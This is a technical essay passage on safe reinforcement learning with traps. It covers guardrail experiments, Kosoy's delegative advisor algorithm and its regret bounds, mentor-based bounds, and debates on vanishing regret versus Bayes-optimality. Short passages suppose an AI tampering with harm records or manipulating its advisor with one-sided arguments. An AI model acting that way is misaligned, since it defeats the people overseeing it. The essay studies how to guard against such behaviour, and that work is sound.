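Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a bandit with ten arms. Each arm has a ten-bit string that the agent knows, and its average reward is the number of places where that string and a hidden string both have a 1. The agent starts with equal weights on all 1,024 possible hidden strings and tends to choose arms with high expected rewards. If any single reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends, so the arms with the highest average rewards are also the most dangerous. An episode also ends after 25 steps or if the guardrail rejects every arm.

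Across 10,000 episodes for each setting, the results depended heavily on α. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely rejected an action and explosions were frequent. With α close to 0, it rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. At intermediate values it did about as well as a guardrail that averages the theories' predictions, sometimes with more deaths and sometimes fewer. The averaging guardrail had no deaths at strict thresholds but many at looser ones. A guardrail given the hidden string generally allowed more reward than the averaging one, but it too had many deaths when its threshold allowed a 10 per cent risk per action.

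The hidden string was random in every episode, so the agent's prior was correct. A correct prior favours averaging, and the experiment therefore does not test the case the cautious bound is meant for, where the prior gives the truth too little weight.

With a prior weight of 1/1,024 for each string, α would have to be below about 0.00005 for the theorem to guarantee 95 per cent reliability. In the experiment, guardrails with much larger values of α still overestimated the risk far more often than the theorem guarantees. However, most of these overestimates were for fairly safe actions. When an action's true risk was 50 per cent, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated it.

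#### Harm that nobody records

A harm bound is still only as reliable as the data about harm. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory that predicts when harm occurs with one that predicts when someone records it. As long as the records are accurate, the two make the same predictions and the ratio of their weights stays the same. If the recording fails, the theory that predicts records gains weight relative to the correct one. With a small enough α, the set very probably contains both theories until the first failure. The guardrail can therefore reject a first attempt to tamper with the records, provided that the correct theory counts tampering as harm.

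Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe an AI system designed to make predictions without pursuing goals. Its guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted odds of harm too far above the odds if the system stayed silent. Under assumptions about training, they prove that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that remains dangerous behind this guardrail. But their theorem measures danger by the Bayesian posterior rather than the true probabilities, and it excludes harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data. The system can therefore cause a catastrophe without contradicting the theorem if the posterior gives a hazard too low a probability.

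## Regret bounds that allow traps by using an advisor

A guardrail can block a dangerous action, but the agent still has to learn which action to take instead. In the two environments with swapped actions, the agent can't learn this safely on its own, but someone who already knows could show it what to do. In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can let an advisor take individual actions. Kosoy proves that Bayesian regret then goes to zero for a finite set of MDPs, even if they contain traps. Clouse studied this setting in 1997 under the name "ask for help", but Kosoy knew of no earlier regret bound for it.

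### A sane advisor

At each step, the agent either acts or delegates to the advisor. If it delegates, the advisor picks the action, which has the same effect as if the agent had taken it. The agent then sees the advisor's choice and the next state.

The advisor is ε-sane if it never takes a trap action and, in every state, takes some optimal action with probability above ε. Optimal here means optimal for all discount factors close enough to one.

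An ε-sane advisor can still be very bad at the task. A bandit has no traps, so with four arms, an advisor that picks at random is ε-sane for any ε below 1/4. If one arm always gives a reward of 1 and the others give nothing, this advisor earns 0.25 per step on average, and an agent that always delegated would have a regret of 0.75 at every discount factor. The agent therefore has to do better than its advisor, which is possible because the second condition concerns single actions. An advisor that takes the optimal action with probability 0.1 at each step might complete a 20-step optimal plan only once in 10^20 attempts, but an agent that has learned the environment can complete it every time.

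### The algorithm

The agent starts with N equally likely hypotheses. Each one specifies the transition probabilities of the environment and the policy of the advisor. The states, actions and rewards are the same in all of them, and the agent knows these. In every hypothesis, the advisor is ε-sane for that hypothesis's environment. So if an action is a trap action under some hypothesis, the advisor never takes it under that hypothesis. This gives the agent a test of safety, which it adds to posterior sampling:

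1. At the start of each interval of T steps, the agent draws a hypothesis from its current beliefs and adopts an optimal policy for it.
2. At each step, it checks the action that this policy recommends. If the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis, the agent takes it. If there is even one remaining hypothesis under which the advisor never would, the agent delegates.
3. It updates its beliefs on the next state and, after delegating, on the advisor's choice.
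4. It discards every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η. If this includes the hypothesis it was following, it takes any action that passes the test until the interval ends, and delegates when no action passes.

With the swapped actions, suppose the advisor always takes the safe action. If the agent draws the first environment, it would take a, but the advisor never takes a under the other hypothesis, so the agent delegates. The advisor's choice rules out one of the two hypotheses, so the agent never needs to delegate again. Its regret is zero in both environments.

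Delegation also helps in the example with 1,000 equally likely environments, where b is slightly better than a in 999 of them and fatal in one. A cautious guardrail blocked b forever. A delegating agent asks the advisor, and if the environment is harmless, the agent can rule out the fatal one as soon as the advisor takes b. Suppose instead that b is fatal, and that the advisor would have taken it with probability 0.1 if it were harmless. Each time the advisor takes a instead, the odds of a harmless environment fall by a tenth. After 66 such delegations, the fatal environment is about as probable as all the others together.

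The threshold η lets the agent take calculated risks. Without it, a hypothesis with a probability of one in a trillion could force the agent to delegate.

### Where the terms of the bound come from

Let A be the number of actions. Let t̄ be the average over the hypotheses of D, the steepest slope of the best value, so that a recoverable mistake loses at most about (1−γ)t̄ on average. Theorem 1 bounds the Bayesian regret by

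C · [ ηN + t̄/T + √((1−γ)T ln N / η) + (1−γ)T (ln N / η²)(1/ε + A) ],

where C is a constant that does not depend on the problem and that Kosoy does not calculate. The theorem assumes that γ is above the Blackwell thresholds of all the hypotheses.

The first term, ηN, covers the risk of discarding the true hypothesis, after which the agent may lose everything. Each discarded hypothesis has probability at most η of being the true one, and the agent can discard at most N−1 hypotheses before none is left.

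The second term is the loss from changing plans. At the end of an interval, the agent may be in a worse state than an optimal policy would have reached, but because it has taken no trap action, it loses only about (1−γ)t̄. The effective horizon contains about 1/((1−γ)T) intervals, so the total loss is about t̄/T.

The third term covers the reward that the agent loses within intervals by following a wrong hypothesis. If knowing the true hypothesis would have earned noticeably more, the rewards also help to tell the hypotheses apart. Kosoy measures the agent's uncertainty as entropy and shows that the square of the expected loss in an interval is at most the expected information gained divided by 2η. The entropy starts at ln N and cannot fall below zero, which limits the total information the agent can expect to gain and therefore the total loss.

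The last term comes from delegation. The agent delegates only when the remaining hypotheses disagree about what the advisor might do, so it learns something from the advisor's choice. Each delegation reduces the entropy on average by an amount at least of order ηε (at least 0.038η when ε = 0.1). The expected number of delegations is therefore at most of order ln N/(ηε), and each can spoil one interval, which has a weight of about (1−γ)T. The second factor of 1/η arises because the proof compares the agent with one that has drawn the true hypothesis, and the agent may draw that hypothesis with a probability as low as η.

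A smaller η reduces the first term but increases the last two, and a longer interval reduces the second but also increases the last two. The best compromise makes η shrink as (1−γ)^(1/4) and T grow as (1−γ)^(−1/4). Corollary 1 then states that the regret in every one of the N environments is below

CΞ(1−γ)^(1/4), where Ξ = (N⁶ ln N (1/ε + A)(t̄ + 1))^(1/4).

Theorem 1 bounds only the average regret over the hypotheses. Dividing by the prior weight of 1/N, as in the proof of Proposition 1, gives a bound for each hypothesis. This multiplies the bound by N, so the N² inside the root becomes N⁶. With high probability, the total number of delegations is at most of order (1−γ)^(−1/4), even if the agent runs forever.

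### The bound in numbers

With 10 hypotheses, ε = 0.1, four actions, t̄ = 9 and the unknown constant C set to 1, Ξ is about 134. The bound on regret falls below 0.01 only when the effective horizon exceeds about 3 × 10^16 steps, which would take 100 million years at ten steps a second or one year at a billion steps a second. Below a horizon of 320 million steps, the bound is above 1, so it doesn't rule out any level of regret.

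For a horizon of 3 × 10^16 steps, the corollary's formulas give η = 0.0001 and T = 10,000. The terms of Theorem 1 are then as follows.

| Source of the loss | Term | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Discarding the true hypothesis | ηN | 0.001 |
| Changing plans between intervals | t̄/T | 0.0009 |
| Following a wrong hypothesis | √((1−γ)T ln N / η) | 0.00008 |
| Delegating | (1−γ)T (ln N / η²)(1/ε + A) | 0.001 |

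(These add up to about 0.003, or 0.03 after multiplying by N, so the constant in the corollary has to be larger than the one in the theorem.)

The required horizon is long largely because the guarantee must hold in each environment. If it only has to hold on average, 3 × 10^12 steps are enough by the same formula. The number of hypotheses matters most. With 1,000 hypotheses instead of 10, the horizon for a regret of 0.01 in each environment rises to about 10^29 steps. These are upper bounds, and an agent may learn much faster, as it does with the swapped actions, but they do not yet give a usable guarantee for a machine with a realistic lifespan.

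The proof also bounds the probability of a trap action. Until the agent discards the true hypothesis, every action it takes on its own has passed the test under that hypothesis, and the advisor takes no trap actions either. The average probability that a trap action ever occurs is therefore at most η(N−1), or 0.0009 in the example. This bound holds however long the agent runs, whereas the one that follows from regret alone weakens with time.

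### An advisor who shows what is valuable

In Kosoy's earlier version, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the agent does not see the rewards and must infer from the advisor's choices what is worth doing. The environments need not be MDPs, and the set of them can be countably infinite. But the advisor must meet a stricter condition. It must be more likely to choose the optimal action than any other, and must avoid other actions more strongly the more value they lose. The parameter β, which measures how strongly the advisor prefers better actions, must grow faster than t^(2/3), where t is the effective horizon.

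Suppose one action leads to a trap, one earns 0 and one earns 1. With t = 1,000,000 and β = t^(2/3), the advisor would take the trap action with probability about e^(−10,000). It would be only about 1 per cent more likely to take the action that earns 1 than the one that earns 0, because choosing wrongly between them loses one step's reward. On its own, the advisor would earn little more than half of the available reward. The agent delegates for order t^(2/3) steps, sees which action the advisor takes most often, and repeats that action from then on. The agent's normalised value approaches 1 as the horizon grows.

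The exponent 2/3 comes from balancing two losses. The agent acts on its own only if some action has an expected loss below t^(−1/3)/β, so over about t steps these actions lose at most t^(2/3)/β. It delegates on about t^(2/3) steps and loses about 1/β on each, so delegation also loses about t^(2/3)/β. For the combined loss to vanish, β must grow faster than t^(2/3). The class of environments is then learnable with the advisor's help, so by Proposition 1 a Bayes-optimal agent learns it.

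The condition implies that the advisor in effect knows the environment. The essay therefore also considers an advisor who has only beliefs about it, and assumes that the agent regards these beliefs as calibrated, so that things the advisor considers 70 per cent likely are true 70 per cent of the time. The Bayes-optimal agent then does as well in the limit as any policy could, judged by the advisor's beliefs. In the example with the swapped actions, an advisor who is 70 per cent sure that a is safe would lead the agent to take a and end up in the trap 30 per cent of the time. The agent's regret does go to zero if the advisor's beliefs cover only a learnable class.

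### A mentor instead of a prior

Kosoy's agent needs a list of hypotheses that includes the truth, while the agent of Plaut and colleagues needs no prior. It starts with a class of policies that contains the mentor's and a way to measure how similar two states are. When the agent asks, the mentor shows what they would do in the current state. States are points in an n-dimensional space, and there can be infinitely many, so the agent may never see the same one twice.

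The agent must therefore transfer what it learns from one state to another. An assumption called local generalisation makes this possible. If the agent in state s takes the action the mentor would take in s′, the probabilities of the next state differ from those under the mentor's own action in s by at most L times the distance between s and s′. For example, advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should be nearly right for a similar spot of 3.1 mm. Without such an assumption, avoiding catastrophe can be impossible even when the class of policies is simple.

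The agent queries the mentor at random times and learns to predict the mentor's actions from the answers. It follows a prediction only if it has already seen the mentor take the same action in a nearby state. Otherwise it asks the mentor. Even a wrong prediction then does little harm, because the action was right in a very similar situation. Over a run of T steps, "nearby" means within a distance of T^(−1/(n+1)), so the agent is more careful in longer runs.

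Plaut and colleagues first consider survival alone. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these probabilities over all steps is the chance of surviving the whole run. They compare the logarithm of this product with what it would be if the mentor had chosen the action in each state the agent visited. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the expected difference is at most of order T^(−1/(2n+2)) if no action is certain to be fatal. A second version adds up the differences in probability instead and does not need that assumption. In both versions, the loss over the entire run goes to zero as T grows, which is a much stronger result than the average loss per step going to zero.

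A bound on reward follows, because an agent whose path departs from the mentor's can lose at most T units of later reward. The expected loss is therefore small if the total risk of departing is small enough. Cumulative regret is of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), and the number of queries grows at the same rate.

| | Kosoy | Plaut and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent starts with | N hypotheses, one of them true | A class of policies and a measure of similarity |
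| What the helper must do | Avoid all trap actions, sometimes act optimally | Follow one fixed policy, good or bad |
| Benchmark for regret | The best policy | The mentor |
| Regret per step, by horizon t or run length T | t^(−1/4) | T^(−1/(2n+2)) |
| Requests for help | t^(1/4) | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |
| Promise about catastrophe | Probability of ever taking a trap action goes to zero | Total risk beyond the mentor's goes to zero |

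In one dimension, the two regret rates are the same. In ten dimensions, regret per step shrinks only as T^(−1/22). Ignoring constants, reducing regret per step to 0.01 takes 10^8 steps in one dimension and 10^44 in ten. In a run of 10^8 steps in ten dimensions, the agent would still ask for help on about 43 per cent of them.

The number of states does not appear in Kosoy's Theorem 1, although Plaut and colleagues write that both earlier regret bounds of this type, Kosoy's and one by Maillard and colleagues, grow linearly with it. It can affect Kosoy's bound only indirectly, for instance because a larger environment may have a larger t̄ or need more hypotheses to describe it.

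They also suggest that a doubling trick would remove the need to know T in advance. This may work for regret per step but not for the guarantee about catastrophe, because, as in the inspection example, later caution cannot undo a risk already taken.

The guarantee also relies on perfect measurements of similarity. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody knows how to build. The theorem holds even if the mentor is reckless, because it only requires the agent to be about as safe as the mentor.

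### Can a person be a sane advisor?

Kosoy's theorem requires an advisor who never takes a trap action. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, a 2017 forerunner of the theorem, concedes that a similar condition is unrealistic for humans, and that a model with this condition cannot describe the use of AI to prevent catastrophes, since the advisor can already avoid all of them. But the essay requires the advisor to meet this condition only outside "corrupt" states, in which the advisor and the reward signal become unreliable, for example because someone has manipulated the advisor. The agent learns to avoid these states as it would a trap.

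A very small chance of advisor error can defeat the algorithm. Suppose that in both environments with swapped actions the advisor takes the fatal action with probability 0.001, and that the agent's hypotheses include this error rate. The advisor might then take either action under either hypothesis, so both actions pass the safety test. The agent never delegates, takes whichever action is best under the first hypothesis it draws, and has a regret of 1/2. Delegating once would have made it 99.9 per cent sure which action was safe. The theorem still holds, because it assumes a sane advisor and this one is not, but its guarantee disappears as soon as the probability of error is above zero. Kosoy hopes to replace the sanity condition with one that allows a low but constant rate of error, and to require the agent's policy to stay close to the advisor's.

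A different objection is that people cannot judge plans they do not understand. One critic imagined an AI halfway through building a nuclear reactor, with an advisor who does not know how reactors work. The advisor may act sensibly when left alone, but sanity requires the advisor to choose well in every state, including states that only the AI's actions would bring about. Another critic described an AI that wants to make paperclips and has built a complicated gadget, which the advisor does not realise is a self-replicating robot.

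Kosoy replied that a sensible advisor would not do something complicated without understanding it, so an agent limited to actions the advisor might take would not either. To keep this from ruling out every ambitious plan, the advisor could write down their reasoning in a diary, which counts as part of the environment. The advisor would start building a reactor only after the diary contained an explanation of how it works. The agent would then have to write such an explanation too, and the advisor could take over at any point because the diary would contain the reasoning behind the plan. The first critic answered that this amounts to requiring the AI to be transparent. Kosoy largely agreed, but saw an advantage in getting transparency from the learning rule instead of adding it by some other technique.

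The diary gives only partial protection against manipulation. The agent can write only explanations that the advisor could have written, but Kosoy acknowledged that the agent could give every argument for a plan and none against it. This reply also depends on the advisor recognising the limits of their own understanding. If the advisor would have switched on the gadget, believing it was harmless, the agent may switch it on too.

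Asked whether the method offers any safety beyond having a human review every action, Kosoy said that the current version more or less makes such a review less work. The advisor must still be ready to take over at any step, which is unrealistic for a machine that acts many times a second. Treating a block of steps as one action would give the advisor more time, but the bound gets exponentially worse as the blocks get longer. If the advisor independently takes the optimal action with probability 0.1 at each step, it gets a block of ten steps right with probability 10^(−10). Other things being equal, the horizon required in the numerical example would then be about 700 million times as long.

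## Vanishing regret or Bayes-optimality as the standard

An advisor can help only with dangers the advisor already knows how to avoid. If nobody has that knowledge, and the prior contains a pair like the two environments with swapped actions, no policy's Bayesian regret goes to zero. When Kosoy first set out the learning-theoretic research programme in 2018, a critic argued with Kosoy in the comments about what to demand of an agent in that case.

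Kosoy asked what assumption about the world would exclude the panel with one button to heaven and one to hell. The critic didn't want to exclude any environment, and argued for giving up on vanishing regret and having the agent maximise expected value under a good prior. In the critic's view, guarantees in the limit may suit bounded optimisation problems, but they can't apply to decisions that steer a whole civilisation.

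### What each standard asks for

Kosoy compared vanishing regret with a weaker standard, which only requires an agent's expected value to approach the Bayes-optimal value as γ approaches one. In terms of regret, the two standards are

vanishing regret: BR(π_γ) → 0,

asymptotic Bayes-optimality: BR(π_γ) − (minimum BR) → 0.

The two standards coincide whenever the minimum Bayesian regret goes to zero. In the example with swapped actions and prior weights of 0.7 and 0.3, always taking *a* is Bayes-optimal, so it meets the weaker standard, while tossing a coin does not. No policy meets the stronger standard of vanishing regret, so that standard gives no reason to prefer *a* to the coin toss, though someone who had to choose would want one.

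The weaker standard is the same as vanishing regret for a prior merged into a single environment. So the dispute is partly about which kinds of ignorance should count against an agent.

### Success that is more than luck

Kosoy's main objection to Bayes-optimality is that it only guarantees good results on average over a broad collection of possible worlds. People worry about a hostile AI because it would probably defeat them in this world, and a theory of intelligence should explain why it would probably win. It should also explain why intelligent animals outcompete those that rely on instinct, and how evolution could produce general intelligence in a rather restricted environment. Humans evolved in prehistoric surroundings and later landed on the moon, which Kosoy thinks would be very surprising if the brain were only a collection of tricks for those surroundings.

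Another commenter suggested that intelligence might consist of many separate innovations, each slightly useful across a fairly broad range of tasks. This would also explain the moon landing, which is therefore weaker evidence for a simple general algorithm than it first appears.

The critic explained the success of animals by selection. Evolution produces animals with many different priors, and those whose priors suit the world survive. An animal could then do well in our world without luck, even if its algorithm were only good on average. But the critic conceded that this doesn't explain why a simple prior that works in our universe exists at all. If physics is simple enough, an agent with unlimited computing power could start out knowing it, but no similar argument covers agents with limited computing power. Selection also can only favour priors that cope with dangers some ancestors met,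 so it gives no protection against new traps.

Kosoy later made the stronger claim that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must have vanishing Bayesian regret for some natural prior. Kosoy intends this to include deep learning algorithms, although nobody can yet describe the right prior or how fast the regret vanishes.

The claim depends heavily on the word "natural". For any policy, even walking in circles, one can define an environment that gives a reward of 1 per step as long as the agent follows that policy, and 0 forever once it deviates. The policy has zero regret under a prior that assigns all its weight to this environment. Until someone specifies which priors are natural, no algorithm could count as a counterexample. As a lead, Kosoy cites a proof that three-layer networks can learn anything that a similar network with smooth components can express. But that result is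 about learning from data collected in advance, where a learner cannot fall into a trap.

### Bayesian paranoia

Kosoy also objects that Bayes-optimality permits Bayesian paranoia. In Kosoy's example, an agent never lifts its left arm because it thinks that doing so may send it to hell. This hypothesis is simple, so a simplicity prior may give it considerable weight.

Even a small perceived chance of disaster can stop an agent from trying an action if it has little to gain, and avoiding many such actions can add up to a large loss. Suppose an agent earns 0.5 per step and has 100 untried actions. Each would permanently add 0.004 per step if it is safe, but the agent gives each an independent 1 per cent chance of being fatal. Trying one is worth 0.99 × 0.504, or about 0.499, which is less than 0.5, and trying several is worse still. The agent therefore tries none of them, and if all are in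 fact safe, it earns 0.5 per step instead of 0.9, however close γ is to one.

This agent has made no mistake given its prior, under which the expected number of fatal actions among the 100 is one and the chance of surviving them all is only 37 per cent. Bayes-optimality alone cannot show whether the agent is too cautious, so someone who calls it paranoid is judging it by a different prior.

The dogmatic prior in Leike and Hutter's 2015 result on bad universal priors is an extreme case of this. It gives positive weight to every computable environment, so including them all is not enough to make a prior good. The critic's proposal therefore needs a way to choose the prior. The critic agreed that specifying one directly seems hard and thought that learning theory might help, but did not expect it to produce by itself an algorithm fit to make big decisions.

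Vanishing regret excludes the paranoid agent, which loses 0.4 per step at every discount factor in a world with positive prior weight, so its Bayesian regret does not vanish. But to make vanishing regret achievable, the designer has to leave out the worlds where the untried actions are fatal, or give the agent a safe way to recognise them. An agent whose prior leaves out those worlds will try all 100 actions and will be destroyed if one of them is fatal.

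Kosoy suspects that some optimism of this kind is part of rationality and points to its track record. Early experimenters with electricity, magnetism and chemical reactions arguably knew too little physics to rule out destroying the world, but they had few other ways to make progress. Edward Teller's suggestion that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere and later worries about a particle collider came only when physicists knew enough to identify specific dangers.

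However, this record comes from a world that survived. As Martin and colleagues observed of Bayesian agents, a survivor never sees the evidence that would most undermine its confidence.

### Why the world might be favourable

Someone who demands vanishing regret has to explain why the real world should belong to a learnable class. Kosoy first suggested that humanity avoids traps mainly because it lives in a fairly forgiving world and, on some level, knows this. A single person or small group can hardly lead all of humanity into a trap, and large numbers of people rarely coordinate on an untried course of action. Human history would then very roughly resemble learning in episodes, with each life as one episode. Similarly, in billions of years of evolution, no gene has destroyed all life on Earth. Kosoy speculated that this explanation is a bad sign for surviving the risks from AI.

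The critic replied that people also avoid traps by thinking. They know nuclear war is bad without having to try it, and preventing it takes continual thought. Another example was CFCs, chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans, which damage the ozone layer. Dealing with them required scientific and political knowledge that nobody is born with or could discover alone in a lifetime. The critic added that most species have gone extinct, and that an outcome in which 99 per cent of people die is unacceptable even if the survivors could rebuild.

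Kosoy answered that passing knowledge from one life to the next fits the model, since a learner carries over what it learned in earlier episodes. Kosoy added that CFCs did not let a small group easily destroy humanity, and that, as far as Kosoy knew, people acted against them only after some damage was apparent. This is a fair answer about CFCs, but as Kosoy acknowledged, it makes the model less relevant to dangers that people must handle correctly the first time.

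Suppose that in a favourable world, people behaving as usual have a one in a million chance of falling into a trap over some period. If an agent is at most 1,000 times as likely as those people to take any given course of action, its chance of falling into a trap is at most one in a thousand. Kosoy proposed basing regret bounds on limits like this one. The protection weakens as the agent optimises harder, because it then moves further from usual behaviour.

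#### Learning about each trap in time

A second proposal was that learners gain knowledge before they need it. Kosoy imagined a series of learners, each more powerful than the last: evolution, humanity, individuals and small groups, and perhaps artificial general intelligence. The first must rarely fall into traps when it starts with no knowledge, and each later learner must rarely do so once it has the observations of those before it.

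The critic objected that people cannot fully explore even the present stage, because that would include starting nuclear wars to test theories of deterrence. Kosoy replied that we learned enough from earlier stages to rule out such a test.

The critic supposed that an agent still gives a 5 per cent probability to nuclear war being good, for example because it would eliminate other destructive technologies for a long time. A posterior-sampling agent would then have a 5 per cent chance of starting a war each time it drew a hypothesis. Kosoy thought that a suitable agent would discard this hypothesis or heavily reduce its weight, because its initial policy, which favours peace, would lose value fastest if the hypothesis were true. That is a reason to expect trouble in learning, but it is not evidence that the hypothesis is false. A Bayes-optimal agent can keep the hypothesis at 5 per cent, because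 it starts the war only if the gain if war is good is more than 19 times the loss if it is bad.

Kosoy also saw a risk of circularity. The assumption that we will understand each danger by the time we face it concerns the prior as a whole, and may just mean that the prior is learnable. Assuming that some basic policy avoids traps has the same problem, because for any learnable class, the learning algorithm itself can serve as that policy. This second assumption is informative only if one restricts the basic policy, for instance by limiting how much computation it uses.

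#### An optimistic prior

Kosoy then tried to build the optimism into the prior. The agent starts from an ordinary simplicity prior and lowers each environment's weight according to the regret that a slightly noisy version of its own best policy would have there. Its best policy depends on the new weights, so the policy and the weights have to be consistent with each other.

In the example with swapped actions, suppose the original weights are equal, the noise is negligible, and each weight is multiplied by e^(−5R), where R is the regret. If the agent takes a, its regret is 0 in the first environment and 1 in the second, so the new weights are 0.993 and 0.007. Taking a is the best policy for these weights, so the solution is consistent. The same calculation with b gives the opposite weights, which are equally consistent. The difficulty is that in either case the agent becomes 99.3 per cent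 sure which action is safe before it has observed anything.

The critic called the proposal a hack because it assumes that the world is favourable to the agent in some general, magical way, and compared this to assuming that objects end up lower than expected instead of having a theory of gravity. The critic preferred to rely on specific features of the world, such as physical laws that are the same everywhere, effects that stay local, and disturbances that dissipate. Kosoy found these reasonable and thought several of them amount to the claim that humanity can reverse most changes as long as nobody applies too much optimising power. Physics isn't reversible, but a lasting source of usable energy such as the sun can make it effectively so.

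Kosoy also suggested that many natural relationships may follow analytic functions, which an agent could extrapolate everywhere from a limited region. The agent could then predict a trap from a safe distance. It could not extrapolate a general computer program this way, because the program can contain an exception for a single untested case.

A later commenter described science in similar terms. If a theory predicts both a disaster and something harmless, people can test the harmless prediction first. The commenter added that a universe without enough regularity for this would probably contain no life. This may explain why the world has been favourable so far, but it does not guarantee a harmless warning about the next technology. The critic objected to concluding that an algorithm designed for favourable environments would be safe to run in ours, not to studying such environments.

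### The difficulty of planning around traps

Computational difficulty is another argument against Bayes-optimality as the standard. In 2018, Kosoy suspected, without proof, that an agent could feasibly approximate it for some learnable classes but not in general. According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, traps make the problem NP-hard, even for a small number of deterministic MDPs with few states. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, where "fast" means that the time grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Nobody has found such a method, and whether one exists is the open question of P versus NP.

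The agenda states this result without proof, but a simple example shows the source of the difficulty. An agent faces a series of 100 junctions and turns left or right at each. In each environment, any one of three particular turns leads to heaven, for example left at junction 2, right at junction 17 or left at junction 60. Every other turn leads to the next junction, or to hell if it is made at the last junction. An agent that knows its environment needs to make only one of the three turns to reach heaven.

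Now suppose the prior gives equal weight to 400 such environments, each with its own three turns. Until the agent reaches heaven, it learns only that it has not arrived yet, so its policy amounts to a list of 100 turns fixed in advance. There are about 10^30 such lists. Finding one that reaches heaven in every environment is the same as solving 3-SAT, the NP-hard problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy all of many three-part conditions. If such a list exists and γ is close enough to one, the Bayes-optimal policy follows one.

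In this example, deciding whether vanishing regret is possible is just as hard, because it depends on whether some list works in all 400 environments. If one does, the environments form a learnable class. If none does, every policy fails in at least one environment with probability at least 1/400.

Removing the trap makes the problem easy. If the last junction led back to the first, the agent could test one hypothesis per round and would need at most 40,000 steps, which is 1 per cent of an effective horizon of four million. Posterior sampling does roughly this. The computational argument is therefore a reason to exclude traps, and requiring only that the class be learnable would not be enough.

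### Kosoy's responses

The 2023 agenda suggests looking for good approximations. It measures a policy π by the share of the possible improvement over some baseline policy π₀ that it achieves:

(expected value of π − expected value of π₀) / (Bayes-optimal value − expected value of π₀).

If the baseline gets 0.5, the Bayes-optimal policy 0.9 and the agent's policy 0.8, the ratio is 0.75.

For the junctions, a planner can quickly find a list that works in at least 7/8 of the environments, because a random list reaches heaven in each environment with probability 7/8. But Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that, unless P equals NP, no fast method can guarantee any fixed fraction above 7/8, even when a perfect list exists. So if the easy list is the baseline, no fast planner can guarantee any fixed positive share of the remaining improvement. A useful ratio would need restrictions on the environments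 or the baseline. Kosoy also asks whether Bayes-optimal planning is harder than the problems in NP, which would make good approximations less likely.

#### Agents that experiment with computations

A second idea is a "metacognitive" agent, which can run programs and observe their output as well as act in the world. It learns about computations the way it learns about an environment. Running a program seldom does irreversible harm, so the agent can make many mistakes in its calculations before it has to act. Kosoy argues that an agent that survives long enough can learn most facts about computations and use them to approximate Bayes-optimal behaviour.

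The agenda takes as its starting point research on learning automata, simple machines with a finite number of internal states. A learner can identify an unknown automaton with a number of questions that grows only polynomially with the automaton's size, if it can both run the automaton on inputs of its choice and propose hypotheses, receiving a counterexample whenever a hypothesis is wrong. Kosoy hopes an agent can plan in the same way. The agent would guess a simplified version of its prior for which planning is easy, and treat any failure of the resulting plan on the true prior as a counterexample.

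At the junctions, such an agent could test lists in simulation before it starts walking. This would help if the environments had some pattern to discover, but in the worst case the search is still NP-hard. Thinking also takes time, and the agent has one minute at the button panel, where no amount of calculation can reveal which button leads to heaven.

#### Expanding the set of safe actions

The third response changes the benchmark. The designer gives the agent some actions known to be safe. By exploring them, the agent may discover other safe actions, and exploring those may reveal still more. The agenda proposes comparing the agent with the best policy that uses only actions the agent can discover to be safe in this way.

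In the example with swapped actions and a third action, "inspect", inspecting is safe from the start, and the agent can learn from enough readings, though never with certainty, which of the other two is safe. Kosoy expects that under a rich prior an agent can at best establish safety approximately. Guaranteeing any kind of optimality for an agent that sometimes takes risks is probably intractable. Kosoy suggests a more limited guarantee, which would apply once the agent's beliefs come close to a prior under which it can discover safe actions step by step.

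In the earlier example with 1,000 environments, action a is safe but gives no information about b. The agent can never discover whether b is safe, so the benchmark leaves b out. An agent that always takes a has no regret by this measure, even in the 999 environments where b is harmless and slightly better. The same would be true if b were much better, so an agent could have the losses of Bayesian paranoia and still have no regret.

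All three responses began as research proposals. Kosoy's published work since then has mostly developed regret bounds for hypotheses that leave part of the environment unspecified, in settings where a bad decision does not prevent the agent from doing well later. Recent guarantees for environments with traps, such as those of Plaut and colleagues, still assume that the agent can ask someone for help.
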